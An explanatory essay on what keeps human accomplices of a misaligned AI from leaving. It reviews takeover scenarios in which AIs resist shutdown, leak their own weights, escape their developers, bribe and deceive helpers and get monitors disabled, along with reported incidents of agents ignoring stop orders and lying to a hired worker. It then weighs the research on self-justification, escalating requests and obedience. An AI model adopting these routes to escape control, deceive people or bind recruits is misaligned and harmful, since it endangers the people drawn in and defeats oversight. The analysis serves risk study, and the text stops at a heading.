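# Complicity, sunk costs and escalating commitment: what keeps an AI's human accomplices from leaving

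## Why a misaligned AI would need human accomplices, and what keeps them

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Researchers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI have written scenarios in which such a system takes power from humanity, and in the best-known of these it has human help. Some of the helpers don't know what they are part of, while others know or partly know and break the law anyway. This second group raises the question of what stops someone who has committed a crime for an AI from walking away.

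An accomplice is a person who has knowingly or half-knowingly done something harmful or illegal for a cause, a group or an AI. The handler is the person, organisation or AI that gives the accomplice tasks. Leaving means no longer helping the handler, whether or not the accomplice goes to the authorities.

Misalignment on a small scale is already familiar. In Fortune (2026), David Krueger, the founder of the organisation Evitable, listed three incidents from a three-week period. An AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) published an article attacking a software engineer after he rejected code it had submitted to his project. An AI safety director at Meta watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk while she told it to stop. A Chinese agent secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. None of these incidents came close to a seizure of power or involved an accomplice.

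### What people have that software lacks

Holden Karnofsky set out the case for human helpers in a 2022 Cold Takes post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumes AIs with only roughly human abilities. By his estimate, whoever trains the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. But people could switch off the servers those copies run on. AIs that meant to overpower humanity would therefore want property that nobody was going to shut down, and one way to get it would be through human allies. The allies could rent servers and acquire land in their own names, with money made by methods the AIs had taught them. Because the property would officially be theirs, the authorities would have trouble noticing anything wrong.

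"Need" is a little strong, because Karnofsky also describes routes that require no allies, such as faking the records on a company's own machines so that the AIs there seem to be working hard for their owner. People are useful because they bring so much with them. Everyone has a body, and almost any adult can legally sign a lease. Some people have access to a laboratory or a server room, and a few have enough authority that others act on their word.

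Physical labour is the easy kind of human help for an AI to get, because it may be able to hire people without winning them over to its cause. Someone who only collects a parcel for a fee is not an accomplice. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* recounts an early test in which an AI could not solve a CAPTCHA, the visual puzzle that websites use to keep bots out, and hired a worker through the odd-jobs service Taskrabbit to do it. When the worker asked whether he was working for a robot, the AI replied that it had a vision impairment. He solved the puzzle and got a 10% tip. The website Rentahuman.ai offers the same arrangement openly. According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, people list their skills and location, and AI agents assign them tasks and pay them in cryptocurrency. The founder reported 10,000 users within 48 hours. However, Gizmodo's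 *Rent-a-Human Site Lets AI Agents Hire an IRL Set of Opposable Thumbs* put the ratio at about one task giver for every thousand task doers, and doubted that agents acting on their own had set the tasks, which included holding up a sign to promote an AI company.

### Scenarios in which the AI is in charge

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has two endings, and in the darker one humanity loses control. Safety researchers at a fictional company, OpenBrain, find signs that its best model, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests and gains power mainly through human actions. Members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders talk to Agent-5 for hours a day and rely on its advice. Despite their discomfort,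 military commanders speed up its deployment in the armed forces because it has convinced them that China is building terrifying weapons. Displaced workers build its factories for enormous salaries, with Agent-5 directing every detail through their phones and augmented-reality glasses.

*AI 2027* is weak support for the idea that a takeover would depend on guilty accomplices. Hardly anyone in the scenario commits a crime for the AI, Agent-5, and blackmail appears only in a parenthesis, as something it might try on an especially stubborn official. The AI Futures Project team was unsure whether even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into betraying their country, so they had Agent-5 use ordinary lobbying and office politics, done extremely well.

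Knowing helpers play a much larger part in *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a later scenario from the same circle. The US government orders Agent-4 shut down, and Agent-4 resists. It leaks its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone with enough computing power can run it. Then it writes to political leaders in several dozen countries, telling them that the United States means to dominate the world and that Agent-4 can help them compete on equal terms. It hints to the more corruptible leaders that it can also help them personally, and it promises that they can shut it off whenever they like. Washington threatens to expel the diplomats of any government that hosts Agent-4 and to restrict its trade, and offers a share of American computing power to governments that accept inspections. More than a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil,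 refuse the inspections and start using Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks. Within weeks many countries have put it in charge of targeting for drone swarms and cruise missiles, and no host government shuts it off. Agent-4 also strengthens hacker groups and criminal syndicates, and works with a few terrorist groups that begin synthesising viruses for it.

Even so, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%, and much of that chance depends on turning humans against each other, so they settle for a deal.

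The third example is a story from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In the story, as retold in SuperSummary's study guide to the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself from its developer and spends months gathering resources. It befriends isolated people and runs social media personas through human proxies. It bribes researchers to get into biological laboratories, supplies criminal organisations with sophisticated tools, and has a human intermediary keep advanced robots in a remote barn. Sable's human helpers resemble a criminal network more than a government, with many minor participants who each see only a small part of the plan.

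These are stories, and they come with caveats. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible path to convey how many options an escaped AI would have. Critics such as Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubt that the options are so good. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* summarises him as arguing that each tool available to the AI in *AI 2027*, including persuasion, is "far from a slam dunk". It replies that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any that people can think of, which may be right but can't be tested. If Buterin is right about persuasion, an AI would find it harder to recruit people and would have more reason to keep the recruits it had.

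### Scenarios in which a person is in charge

In other scenarios, the AI does exactly what its controllers want. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents a dilemma in which a misaligned general-purpose AI may disempower humanity, but an aligned one may give the few people who control it more power than anyone can safely hold.

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a scenario in which OpenBrain's chief executive wants the company's AIs to be secretly loyal to him. An AI can do the technical work, but only if somebody disables some monitors and opens some databases. He already has many of the permissions this requires. To get the rest, he tells a few submissive employees on the security and alignment teams that he is confidentially investigating spies, and asks them to grant him access discreetly. They do, and he needs almost no other human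 help. The team's guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, if no AI takes over first, range from 2% to 20%.

Those employees had a cover story and may have had doubts. If they later worked out what they had helped with, they would also have a reason to keep quiet.

Accomplices also could not be sure whom they had served, and one who believes the handler is human may be wrong. The AI Futures Project points out that a chief executive using a loyal AI looks much the same from outside as an AI using a chief executive it will later turn on. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought on how a small group could seize power with AI, similarly points out that coup leaders might rely on a system that only pretends to be loyal, win, and then lose everything to it.

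The same Forethought report explains why it would matter if outsiders could win accomplices back. Even dictators need soldiers for their armies and civil servants for their governments, and these people can withdraw their support. Sable loses its robots if the man who owns the barn calls the police, and the chief executive's coup may fail if the security engineer reports the odd request. Even a small number of people can matter, since coups have succeeded with just a few battalions.

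But the opportunity does not last. Advanced AI could replace soldiers and civil servants, and Forethought expects that a coup leader could then replace even close allies with machines. In *AI 2027*, humans could probably still shut down Agent-5 at the end of 2027, but two years later robots do the work and nobody's resignation would change anything. An accomplice has the most leverage early, while the handler still depends on human help, but that is also when the accomplice has the least evidence of where the tasks are leading.

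### Joining and staying

People in the scenarios join the AIs for several reasons. Researchers take bribes from Sable. Heads of government host Agent-4 partly because they believe its account of American ambitions. The OpenBrain employees help because they are deceived and the official because of blackmail, while the lonely people Sable befriends presumably help out of attachment.

The reasons accomplices stay get far less attention than the reasons they join, and the two may differ. Suppose a man leases servers for an AI under a false name because it pays him well, and six months later the payments stop. If he keeps helping, he must have another reason, which the false lease itself may have created.

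A lock is any effect of a person's past acts that makes leaving harder than it was before those acts. Continuing wages do not count, because they would tempt a newcomer just as much. In *AI 2027*, officials come to feel that losing Agent-5 would be like being "abandoned by your best friend". That kind of dependence does not count either, because it would also keep someone who had never broken a law from leaving. The nearest thing to a lock in that story is the committee's earlier decision that things were probably fine, which makes it easy to persuade in November.

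Five locks could plausibly keep an accomplice from leaving. In self-justification, a person who has done harm comes to believe it was right, which is more comfortable than feeling like a wrongdoer. In stepwise escalation, each task makes the next, slightly worse one seem like more of the same. People may also go on with a failing course because of sunk costs, which are the money, effort or risk they have already put in and can't recover. Identity fusion is a feeling of oneness with a group, person or cause, so that leaving would mean losing part of oneself. It counts as a lock only to the extent that the person's acts for the cause produced or deepened it. The fifth lock is fear of punishment, since the crime gives the police a reason to arrest the accomplice and may give the handler something to reveal.

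Self-justification, escalation, sunk costs and fusion are internal to the accomplice, and could keep someone from leaving even if nobody would ever discover the crime. Fear is also a feeling, but it is a response to the person's circumstances, such as a criminal statute or a folder of saved messages. A prosecutor can change those circumstances by promising not to charge the person, but that promise does little for someone who is convinced that the crime was right and does not want to leave. Anyone trying to win accomplices back would have to know which kind of motive was keeping them, and many accomplices may have both.

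### The selection effect

Much of the evidence on locks shares a weakness, the selection effect. People who do more for a cause often turn out to be more committed to it, but this may be because they were more committed from the start, not because doing more increased their commitment.

Accomplices can be more loyal to an AI than people who refused to help it, even if the crime did nothing to bind them, because people who already sympathise with the AI are more likely to agree. Suppose an AI asks 100 people to lease servers for it under false names. Twenty of them already sympathise with it, and 16 of those agree. Of the other 80, eight agree. Suppose also that signing a lease has no effect on anyone's loyalty, and that a year later three quarters of the sympathisers and a quarter of the others are willing to help. Then 14 of the 24 people who signed (58%) are willing to help, compared with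 21 of the 76 who refused (28%).

| | People | Willing to help a year later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed a false lease | 24 | 14 | 58% |
| Refused | 76 | 21 | 28% |

The people who committed the crime are twice as likely to stay loyal as those who didn't, even though the crime had no effect on their loyalty. A researcher who met them only at the end of the year could easily conclude that committing the crime strongly discourages people from leaving.

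The cleanest remedy is to choose at random who performs the act, so that the two groups start out alike. Psychologists can do this with small acts, such as telling a lie in a laboratory, but not with serious crimes such as arson. The evidence on serious crimes comes from people who chose to join or were forced to. Forced recruits are especially informative because they did not join out of commitment. If they also stay once the force has gone, selection is a poor explanation, and a better one is that taking part made it hard for them to leave.

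How many accomplices a rescuer could hope to free depends on how their crimes are linked to their staying. If crimes create loyalty, or trap people without it, many accomplices would leave once someone gave them a way out. If the link exists mainly because loyal people commit more of the crimes, the accomplices who have done the most are mainly believers, and an offer of leniency would mostly reach the half-hearted, who were closest to leaving anyway.

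## How people justify a harmful act after committing it

A man who leases servers for an AI under a false name may well think of himself as honest. Once he has signed, that belief conflicts with his knowledge that he lied on a contract. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when they have acted against their beliefs. In 1957 the American psychologist Leon Festinger argued that this discomfort drives people to resolve the conflict. They can't take back the act, so they often change the belief instead.

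An accomplice who changed their beliefs in that way would be justifying the act to themselves, which would make it harder for them to leave. The evidence for Festinger's theory is weaker than its place in most psychology textbooks suggests.

### From discomfort to relief

Instead of changing the belief, people can get relief by playing down the harm. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, an open textbook chapter, gives the example of a meat eater who decides "ethical meat" doesn't really harm animals. Others blame the victim or tell themselves they had no choice. Some admit they did wrong and try to make up for it.

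The last column below shows how each of these might affect an accomplice's chances of leaving. It is an inference from the theory, not an experimental result.

| Way to get relief | What the man with the false lease might think | Likely effect on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Change the belief | The AI deserves help and the law is wrong | Harder, because he sees nothing to regret |
| Belittle the harm | It's only a lease | Harder, until the harm becomes obvious |
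| Blame the victim | The landlord is a crook anyway | Harder, and cheating the landlord again gets easier |
| Deny having had a choice | I was broke and had to do it | Small, once the pressure has gone |
| Confess | I did wrong and want to put it right | Easier, and confessing to the police usually is leaving |

So dissonance does not automatically bind anyone. The same discomfort could lead one man to defend the AI and another to turn himself in.

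### One dollar or twenty

The theory also predicts how much discomfort an act should cause. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) propose that total dissonance depends on D / (D + C), where D is the sum of everything a person knows that clashes with the act and C is the sum of everything that supports it, such as a payment or a threat.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the man's honesty counts for 6 against the false lease. A small fee that counts for 2 makes the ratio 6/8, or 0.75, while a large fee that counts for 18 makes it 6/24, or 0.25. If he is badly paid, he can't tell himself that he did it for the money, so he is under more pressure to decide that the lease was fine. A handler who wanted accomplices to believe in what they were doing would therefore pay them just enough to get the job done.

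An earlier researcher, Herbert Kelman, had instead reasoned that bigger rewards would change opinions more, although his data suggested the opposite.

Festinger and Carlsmith tested the prediction on 71 male students at Stanford. Each man spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off, then half an hour turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told some of the men that an assistant had failed to turn up. He offered them either $1 or $20 (roughly $200 today) to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. This participant was really a student working for the researchers. When she mentioned that a friend had found the experiment boring, most of the men assured her it was very interesting.

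Afterwards an interviewer, who seemed to be running a separate survey and didn't know which group each man was in, asked the men to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. Men who had told no lie gave an average rating of −0.45. Those who had lied for $20 averaged −0.05, which is hardly different, but those who had lied for $1 averaged +1.35.

Festinger and Carlsmith secretly recorded the conversations to check whether the men paid $1 had tried harder to persuade and so talked themselves into believing what they said. Raters who didn't know the payments judged the men paid $20 slightly more convincing, if anything.

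Each group in the experiment had only 20 men, after the researchers excluded 11 others. Five of those had become suspicious, and the other six had resisted the lie in some way. In the $1 group, two told the woman the truth, one refused the job, and one demanded her phone number so that he could explain everything later. In the $20 group, two refused.

One would expect these people to go on thinking that the tasks were dull, and the $1 group lost twice as many of them. If all six had rated the tasks −3, including them would have cut the gap between the groups from 1.40 points to about 0.94. The selection effect can also occur in a randomised experiment if researchers exclude people after random assignment.

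### The test in 39 laboratories

Later researchers mostly varied how free participants felt to refuse, rather than how much they were paid. Usually, students write an essay in favour of a policy they oppose. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse, and just tells the others to start writing. Those who felt free have no excuse for what they wrote, so in theory their views should move further towards the policy. If that also held for crimes, volunteers would be more likely than people who acted under orders to come to believe in what they had done.

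Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of this idea in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They improved the design of a 1983 experiment that had ten students per group. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, and the main analysis covered 3,822 of them. At nearly every university, the unpopular policy was a rise in tuition fees. The students believed that a committee would read their arguments before deciding.

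One group agreed to write in favour of the policy after the experimenter reminded them that it was "completely up to you". A second group was told to write in favour of it. The third group, who were also free to refuse, suggested other topics for the university to look into. Most students had rated the policy at least a week earlier, and everyone rated it straight after writing.

| Average rating | In favour, free to refuse | In favour, on instruction | Other topics, free to refuse |
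|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since the first rating | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Students who were reminded that they could refuse felt much freer than students who were following instructions, but they changed their minds no more. The results barely varied between laboratories, and they stayed the same when the researchers left out students who had refused or ignored the task.

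Both groups that wrote in favour of the policy moved about half a point further towards it than the third group did. This effect is small, around 0.3 standard deviations, and the average student still firmly opposed the policy.

It is less clear why the students changed their views. Those who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and conflicted, as the theory predicts. Sleegers considered the shift important because it "tends to support the core hypothesis", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. But among the students who were free to refuse, those who felt worse while writing ended up less favourable to the policy. One might expect the opposite if discomfort made people change their minds. Perhaps the students who hated the policy most felt worst and changed their views least.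 Vaidis and colleagues did not design the study to trace the role of feelings, and they warn against reading much into this result.

Another explanation is that the students persuaded themselves. Unlike the third group, they had spent up to five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees, and some of those reasons may have seemed good. Vaidis and colleagues could not rule this out. They found self-perception, the idea that people infer their opinions from their own behaviour, less convincing because it would not explain why the students felt conflicted.

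These explanations have different implications for accomplices. If discomfort changes people's views, any crime that troubles an accomplice could have that effect. If people change their views by thinking up arguments, a woman who silently delivers a parcel for an AI has little reason to change hers. She would have more reason if the AI also asked her to write a page on why its cause was just.

### Objections and replies

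Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones, two psychologists who defend dissonance theory, objected that the students who were told what to do had not felt very constrained, since their average rating was close to the middle of the scale. If these students felt moderately free, they may have experienced dissonance too, and the researchers would have been comparing two groups who both felt more or less like volunteers.

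Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied that the equivalent group in nine earlier studies had reported feeling even freer. The researchers in those studies still took their results as support for the theory. Theorists also disagree on how unfree a person must feel before the discomfort goes away.

The Harmon-Joneses also suggested that the essays were too long and that a short warm-up task had made the issue seem less important. Another suggestion was that students blamed their discomfort on the pandemic or a nervous experimenter, and so felt no need to change their minds. Sleegers and colleagues answered that misplaced blame should also have wiped out the effect of writing the essay, but that effect remained. If a short warm-up task can cancel dissonance, then dissonance can't matter much in ordinary life, because people are nearly always doing something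 else before they make a decision.

Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the same data in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, looking at how free each student reported feeling rather than comparing the groups. Students who had argued for the policy moved towards it only if they felt free, as the theory predicts.

However, the researchers had not randomly assigned how free students felt. Sleegers and colleagues point out that a student who strongly opposed higher fees might both feel less free while writing and be less likely to change their attitude. In that case, differences between students would produce the link between feeling free and attitude change. The group that wrote about other topics showed the opposite link, and it is unclear how the theory would explain that.

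The replication does not refute dissonance theory, as the researchers who ran it agree. It tested one procedure, in which a polite experimenter gave an instruction. That is nothing like a threat to someone's family, so we can learn little from it about people whom a handler really coerces. But it removes much of the reason to believe that free choice makes the difference, because the older evidence is so thin. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 studies that used the essay method and found an average of about 17 people per group. They calculated that detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology takes 86 per group. None of the earlier studies had more than 70, and none had registered its plan in advance.

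The evidence for other kinds of relief has the same problem. For example, the experiments on belittling an act and on denying responsibility for it had about 10 to 16 people per group. Sleegers and colleagues also worry that the theory is hard to disprove because it allows so many forms of relief. When people don't change their beliefs, a defender of the theory can always say they got relief in a way nobody measured.

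There is still evidence that people who argue against their own view move slightly towards the position they argued, whether or not they felt free to refuse. The researchers measured this shift within minutes, after students had done something legal that required little sacrifice, so nobody can infer from it how far committing a serious crime would shift someone's views, or for how long.

### Closer to harm

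Andy Martens and colleagues (2007) came closer to real harm in *Killing Begets Killing*. They asked students to drop pill bugs (woodlice) into what looked like a grinding machine. The students thought they were killing the bugs, but the bugs survived. In a practice task, the researchers had some students kill more bugs than others. Then all the students had a short time to kill as many as they liked.

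In two studies, students who had killed more bugs during practice went on to kill more, but only if they saw some similarity between themselves and the bugs. Martens and colleagues had expected this because killing a creature that seems a little like oneself should be more disturbing and so need more justification, and killing again treats the first killing as acceptable. In a third study, students who had killed more during practice felt better the more they killed afterwards.

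The selection effect can't explain these results, because the researchers decided who killed more at the start. But practice might have made the students faster or more comfortable with the machine. In a 2010 follow-up, Martens and two colleagues reported an effect beyond that of practice.

The study still has severe limits. The effect depended on how similar to bugs the students felt, which the researchers did not assign at random. The students were also obeying a scientist in a setting where killing bugs was plainly allowed, and they had no police or victim's family to worry about. Killing more bugs doesn't show that they believed it was right. The result fits self-justification, but it would also fit if a second harmful act feels less shocking than the first. Either would worry someone trying to stop an accomplice, but only self-justification would take an argument about right and wrong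 to undo.

### The flood that never came

Self-justification might also protect an accomplice's faith in the AI. If the AI promises that nobody will get hurt and then somebody does, the accomplice could leave in disgust. But he could also become more devoted, because admitting that the AI lied would mean admitting that he had committed crimes for a liar.

For nearly seventy years, the best-known evidence for the second reaction was *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes the followers of Dorothy Martin, who had predicted that a great flood would come in 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful. Neither came. According to the book, the group then believed more strongly than before and began looking for converts. The book argues that such deeply committed people found it easier to recruit others than to accept that they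 had been wrong.

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), the independent scholar Thomas Kelly argues that nearly the opposite happened. Martin recanted, the group dissolved, and its members stopped trying to win converts. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that Kelly used articles from the time, original notes by one of the book's authors, and information about the members' later lives. Kelly concludes from newly unsealed archives that the book's central claims were false and that its authors knew it.

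The researchers had also taken part in the events they were studying. Kelly describes invented psychic messages, covert manipulation and interference in a child welfare investigation. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted to having "precipitated" the climax of the story. Even if the followers had become more fervent, it would be hard to tell how much of that the researchers had caused.

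According to a defence of the theory in Psychology Today, Festinger and his colleagues never said that disproof always strengthens belief, only that it does so under particular conditions and that the effect need not last. The article also points to thousands of later experiments on dissonance. The first point is fair, and the theory does not depend on a single group of believers. The second point is weaker, because the number of experiments is reassuring only if they were large enough to trust, and the essay studies were not.

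Other groups with failed prophecies would be better evidence. Kelly notes that scholars who later observed such groups generally did not find what the book described. An early example is Hardyck and Braden's 1962 study of a Pentecostal sect that had expected an apocalypse. Kelly titled a companion paper *Failed prophecies are fatal*.

If Kelly is right, a good time to approach an accomplice is when a handler's promises visibly fail. But Martin's followers were not criminals, so they could go home without fear of arrest, and that may have made it much easier to admit their mistake.

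### What might loosen self-justification

An accomplice who has come to think a crime was right won't welcome hearing that it was wrong. If the theory is correct, hearing this will bring the discomfort back. A stranger's accusation is also easy to reject. Psychologists have looked for ways to make the discomfort easier to bear, so that people don't have to defend what they did.

One way people live with having done something wrong is self-affirmation, which means reminding themselves of something they value about themselves. Claude Steele argued that people care more about feeling good and capable overall than about whether each act fits each belief, so someone who feels secure as a father or a musician can accept having done wrong. For a 1983 paper, Steele and Thomas Liu had students write in favour of higher tuition fees. Students who cared a lot about economics and politics did not show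 the usual shift towards what they had written if they answered questions about those values before giving their opinion on the fees.

Hart Blanton and colleagues reported in 1997 that affirmation can backfire, depending on which quality is praised. They had students write essays arguing against funding for facilities for disabled people, then gave some of them flattering feedback. Students told they were creative justified their essays less, while those told they were compassionate justified them more, presumably because the praise reminded them of the standard they had just broken. If so, telling an accomplice who has hurt someone "we know you're a kind person" could be a mistake, and talking about his work or his children would be safer.

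These findings are weak evidence to base a policy on. The tables that Sleegers and colleagues compiled list two of the 1983 experiments, one with 76 people in six conditions and one with 24 people in four conditions, with six people in each. The 1997 experiment had 91 people in six conditions. All three used the essay method, so they share its weaknesses.

Discomfort is one of the things that might make an accomplice confess. Affirmation could relieve it, and he might then feel better about himself and go on leasing servers. It would make more sense to offer affirmation together with a specific next step, such as a lawyer's phone number.

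Another approach is to condemn the act without condemning the person. Psychologists distinguish guilt, the feeling of having done a bad thing, from shame, the feeling of being a bad person. June Tangney, Jeffrey Stuewig and Andres Martinez (2014) followed 476 people who had been in an American jail. Those more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in the first year after release. Shame was linked to more reoffending when it led people to blame others, and to less when it didn't. But people who feel guilt easily probably differ in many other ways, so the study doesn't show that making someone feel guilty rather than ashamed would change what they do.

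The criminologist John Braithwaite argued that offenders respond better when people who respect them disapprove of the crime and then accept them back. In the 1990s, researchers working with police in Canberra, Australia, tested this more directly by randomly sending some offenders to court and others to a meeting with their supporters and, where there was one, the victim. Lawrence Sherman, Heather Strang and Daniel Woods reported in 2000 that young violent offenders who went to meetings committed about 38 fewer offences a year per 100 offenders than those who went to court. Drunk drivers did slightly worse after meetings, and young people who had stolen showed no clear difference.

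Random assignment makes selection a poor explanation for these differences. But a meeting differs from a trial in many ways besides its attitude to the offender, and an apology to an injured person may matter more than anything the police say. The drunk drivers usually had no victim to face, and an accomplice who has rented out a server room for an AI may have none either, or none he could name.

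## How small requests lead to serious crimes

A handler who wants a laboratory burgled can first ask a recruit to photograph the building, then to copy a colleague's pass, then to leave a door unlocked. Each request is only slightly worse than the last. The handler and the recruit need never meet. Prosecutors say, for example, that a contact on Telegram directed the 2025 arson attacks on property linked to Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister.

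Psychologists have mostly studied a milder version of this escalation, the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people are more likely to agree to a large request after agreeing to a small one. In the first experiment, the small request was to answer questions about soap.

### The original experiments

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published both original experiments in 1966, and Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* describes their paper in detail. In the first experiment, a man claiming to be from a consumers' group phoned housewives in Palo Alto, California. He asked some of them a few questions about household soaps. He asked others whether they would answer the questions, then said he was only lining people up for the survey. He just described the survey to a third group. Three days later, these women got a second call, and a fourth group got their first. The caller asked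 each woman to let five or six men spend two hours in her home, counting and classifying everything she used for cleaning or cooking.

The second experiment covered 112 residents, nearly all of them women. Researchers asked some to put a three-inch safe-driving sign in a window. They asked others to display a small "Keep California Beautiful" sign, or to sign a petition about safe driving or the state's beauty. Two weeks later, different researchers asked everyone to accept a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign that would hide most of the front of the house for at least a week.

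| Large request | First contact | Agreed to the large request |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour home visit | Asked to answer questions about soap | 52.8% |
| | Asked only whether they would answer | 33.3% |
| | Heard a description of the survey | 27.8% |
| | None | 22% |
| Huge driving sign | Asked to display a small driving sign | 76% |
| | Asked for one of the other three small favours | 47% |
| | None | Under 20% |

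Freedman and Fraser counted everybody they had approached, including people who turned down the small request, which kept the selection effect from inflating their result. About a third of the women refused to answer questions about soap, and none of them later accepted the visit, so about 79% of the women who did answer must have accepted it (52.8 divided by 66.7). Comparing that 79% with the 22% in the group without an earlier call would exaggerate the effect of the small request, because the 79% leaves out the least cooperative third.

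The same numbers give a rough estimate of how much of the increase is due to sorting. If a third of the women without an earlier call would also have refused the soap questions, and that whole third refused the visit, then about 33% of the remaining women accepted it. Dropping the uncooperative women would then raise the rate from 22% to 33%, and the questions themselves would have a much larger effect, raising it from 33% to 79%.

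### Why a small favour might lead to a large one

Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who do a small favour start to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things, an idea psychologists later called self-perception. This would explain why signing a petition about California's beauty made people more willing to display a sign about driving. After running a few errands, an accomplice might similarly conclude that he is someone who helps this AI.

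A second explanation is that people want to be consistent, or at least to look consistent. Someone who had put up a small driving sign would feel odd objecting to a big one, even if their view of themselves hadn't changed. This explanation fits the higher figure, 76%, for people whose two requests matched.

People may also feel involved with whoever is asking, which makes refusing awkward. This can't fully explain the signs, because a stranger made the second request. It may matter more in low-balling, a related tactic in which someone agrees to a request and then learns that it is more demanding than they thought. Burger and Caputo (2015) combined the published experiments on low-balling and found that it works reliably, especially if people agreed in public and the added burden is small. They think commitment to the person plays a part, along with commitment to the action and concern about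 how one looks. A driver who has promised to deliver a parcel for an AI, and then learns that it has to cross a border, is in roughly this position.

The evidence does not fit the self-perception explanation well. On that explanation, a bigger first favour should have more effect because it reveals more about the person, but *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of many studies, did not find this. Dolinski (2009) adds that people receive several requests on an ordinary day and grant only some of them. It is hard to see why one favour for a researcher should shape someone's self-image for two weeks despite so many other favours and refusals in between.

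### A small effect that often fails

Later studies found much smaller effects than Freedman and Fraser did. In a 1983 review, Arthur Beaman and colleagues reported that nearly half the studies had found no effect or the opposite of the expected one. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* put the correlation between getting a small request first and agreeing to the large one at 0.17, even under the best conditions. If about half of people agree overall, that is a gap of 17 percentage points, such as 58% agreeing after a small request and 41% without one. The gap was 31 points in the soap experiment and almost 60 for the matching signs.

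The first favour can even reduce later help. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* contrasts the foot-in-the-door effect with the possibility that someone who has worn a ribbon for blood donation may feel they have done their part.

In a 1999 review, Jerry Burger argued that studies of the foot-in-the-door tactic had mixed results because several processes operate at once and sometimes have opposite effects. The tactic works better when people carry out the first request, when someone tells them how helpful they are, and when the second request continues the first. It tends to fail if they were paid for the first favour or hear that few others agreed to it. It can backfire if the same person immediately asks for more.

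An AI that hires strangers for odd jobs would not meet some of the conditions in which the effect appears. It would pay for each errand and would probably send the next request from the same account within hours. People might well accept, but they would do it for the money, which would not stop them from leaving. An AI that first befriended someone, then asked for unpaid help and praised them for it, would come closer to meeting the conditions.

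*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, by Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), repeated the home-visit experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the tactic worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Fewer people agreed to the visit over time. If almost nobody will let six strange men into the house, an earlier phone call about soap has little chance of changing that, so the failure may have more to do with home visits than with small requests. The 2003 round also took place before psychologists commonly registered their plans in advance, and the two rounds together are not comparable to the 39-laboratory test of cognitive dissonance.

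### Thirty switches

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which he ran at Yale in the early 1960s, an experimenter told each participant to give another man an electric shock whenever the other man made a mistake in a memory test, and to move up one switch each time. There were 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The participants, all men, believed they were harming the victim, but he was an actor who received no shocks.

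The design resembles a handler's series of escalating tasks. The first shock is trivial, and no step is much worse than the one before. A man who has just given a 150-volt shock has no obvious reason to refuse to give one of 165, and stopping might mean admitting that he should have stopped earlier.

In the version Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 men continued to 450 volts. Nobody stopped before the 300-volt shock, when the victim pounded on the wall. Five men refused to go on after that shock, and four more after the next one, when he pounded again and then fell silent. The other five stopped between 330 and 375 volts. So refusals clustered around events that the men could not easily treat as more of the same, rather than increasing evenly with the voltage.

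In other versions, the victim complained aloud and first demanded to be let out at 150 volts. Dominic Packer reanalysed eight of the experiments in 2008 and found that participants were most likely to refuse at that point. In one of the eight, 33 of 40 participants went past 150 volts, and 26 of those 33 (79%) continued to the end.

Ignoring the victim's demand may have committed people to ignoring everything that followed, which would explain the 79%. Alternatively, the seven who had stopped by then may simply have been the least obedient, or the surest that the shocks were real. Gina Perry and colleagues reported in 2020 that participants who fully believed the shocks were real tended to stop earlier. Milgram's results can't show which explanation is right, because he never compared gradually increasing shocks with a sudden order to give 450 volts.

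Milgram showed that gradual steps are not enough by themselves to make people give severe shocks. In one version of his experiment, participants had the same 30 switches but could choose any of them for each mistake, and nobody told them to go higher. Only two of 40 went past the level at which the victim first protested loudly.

### Dishonesty in small steps

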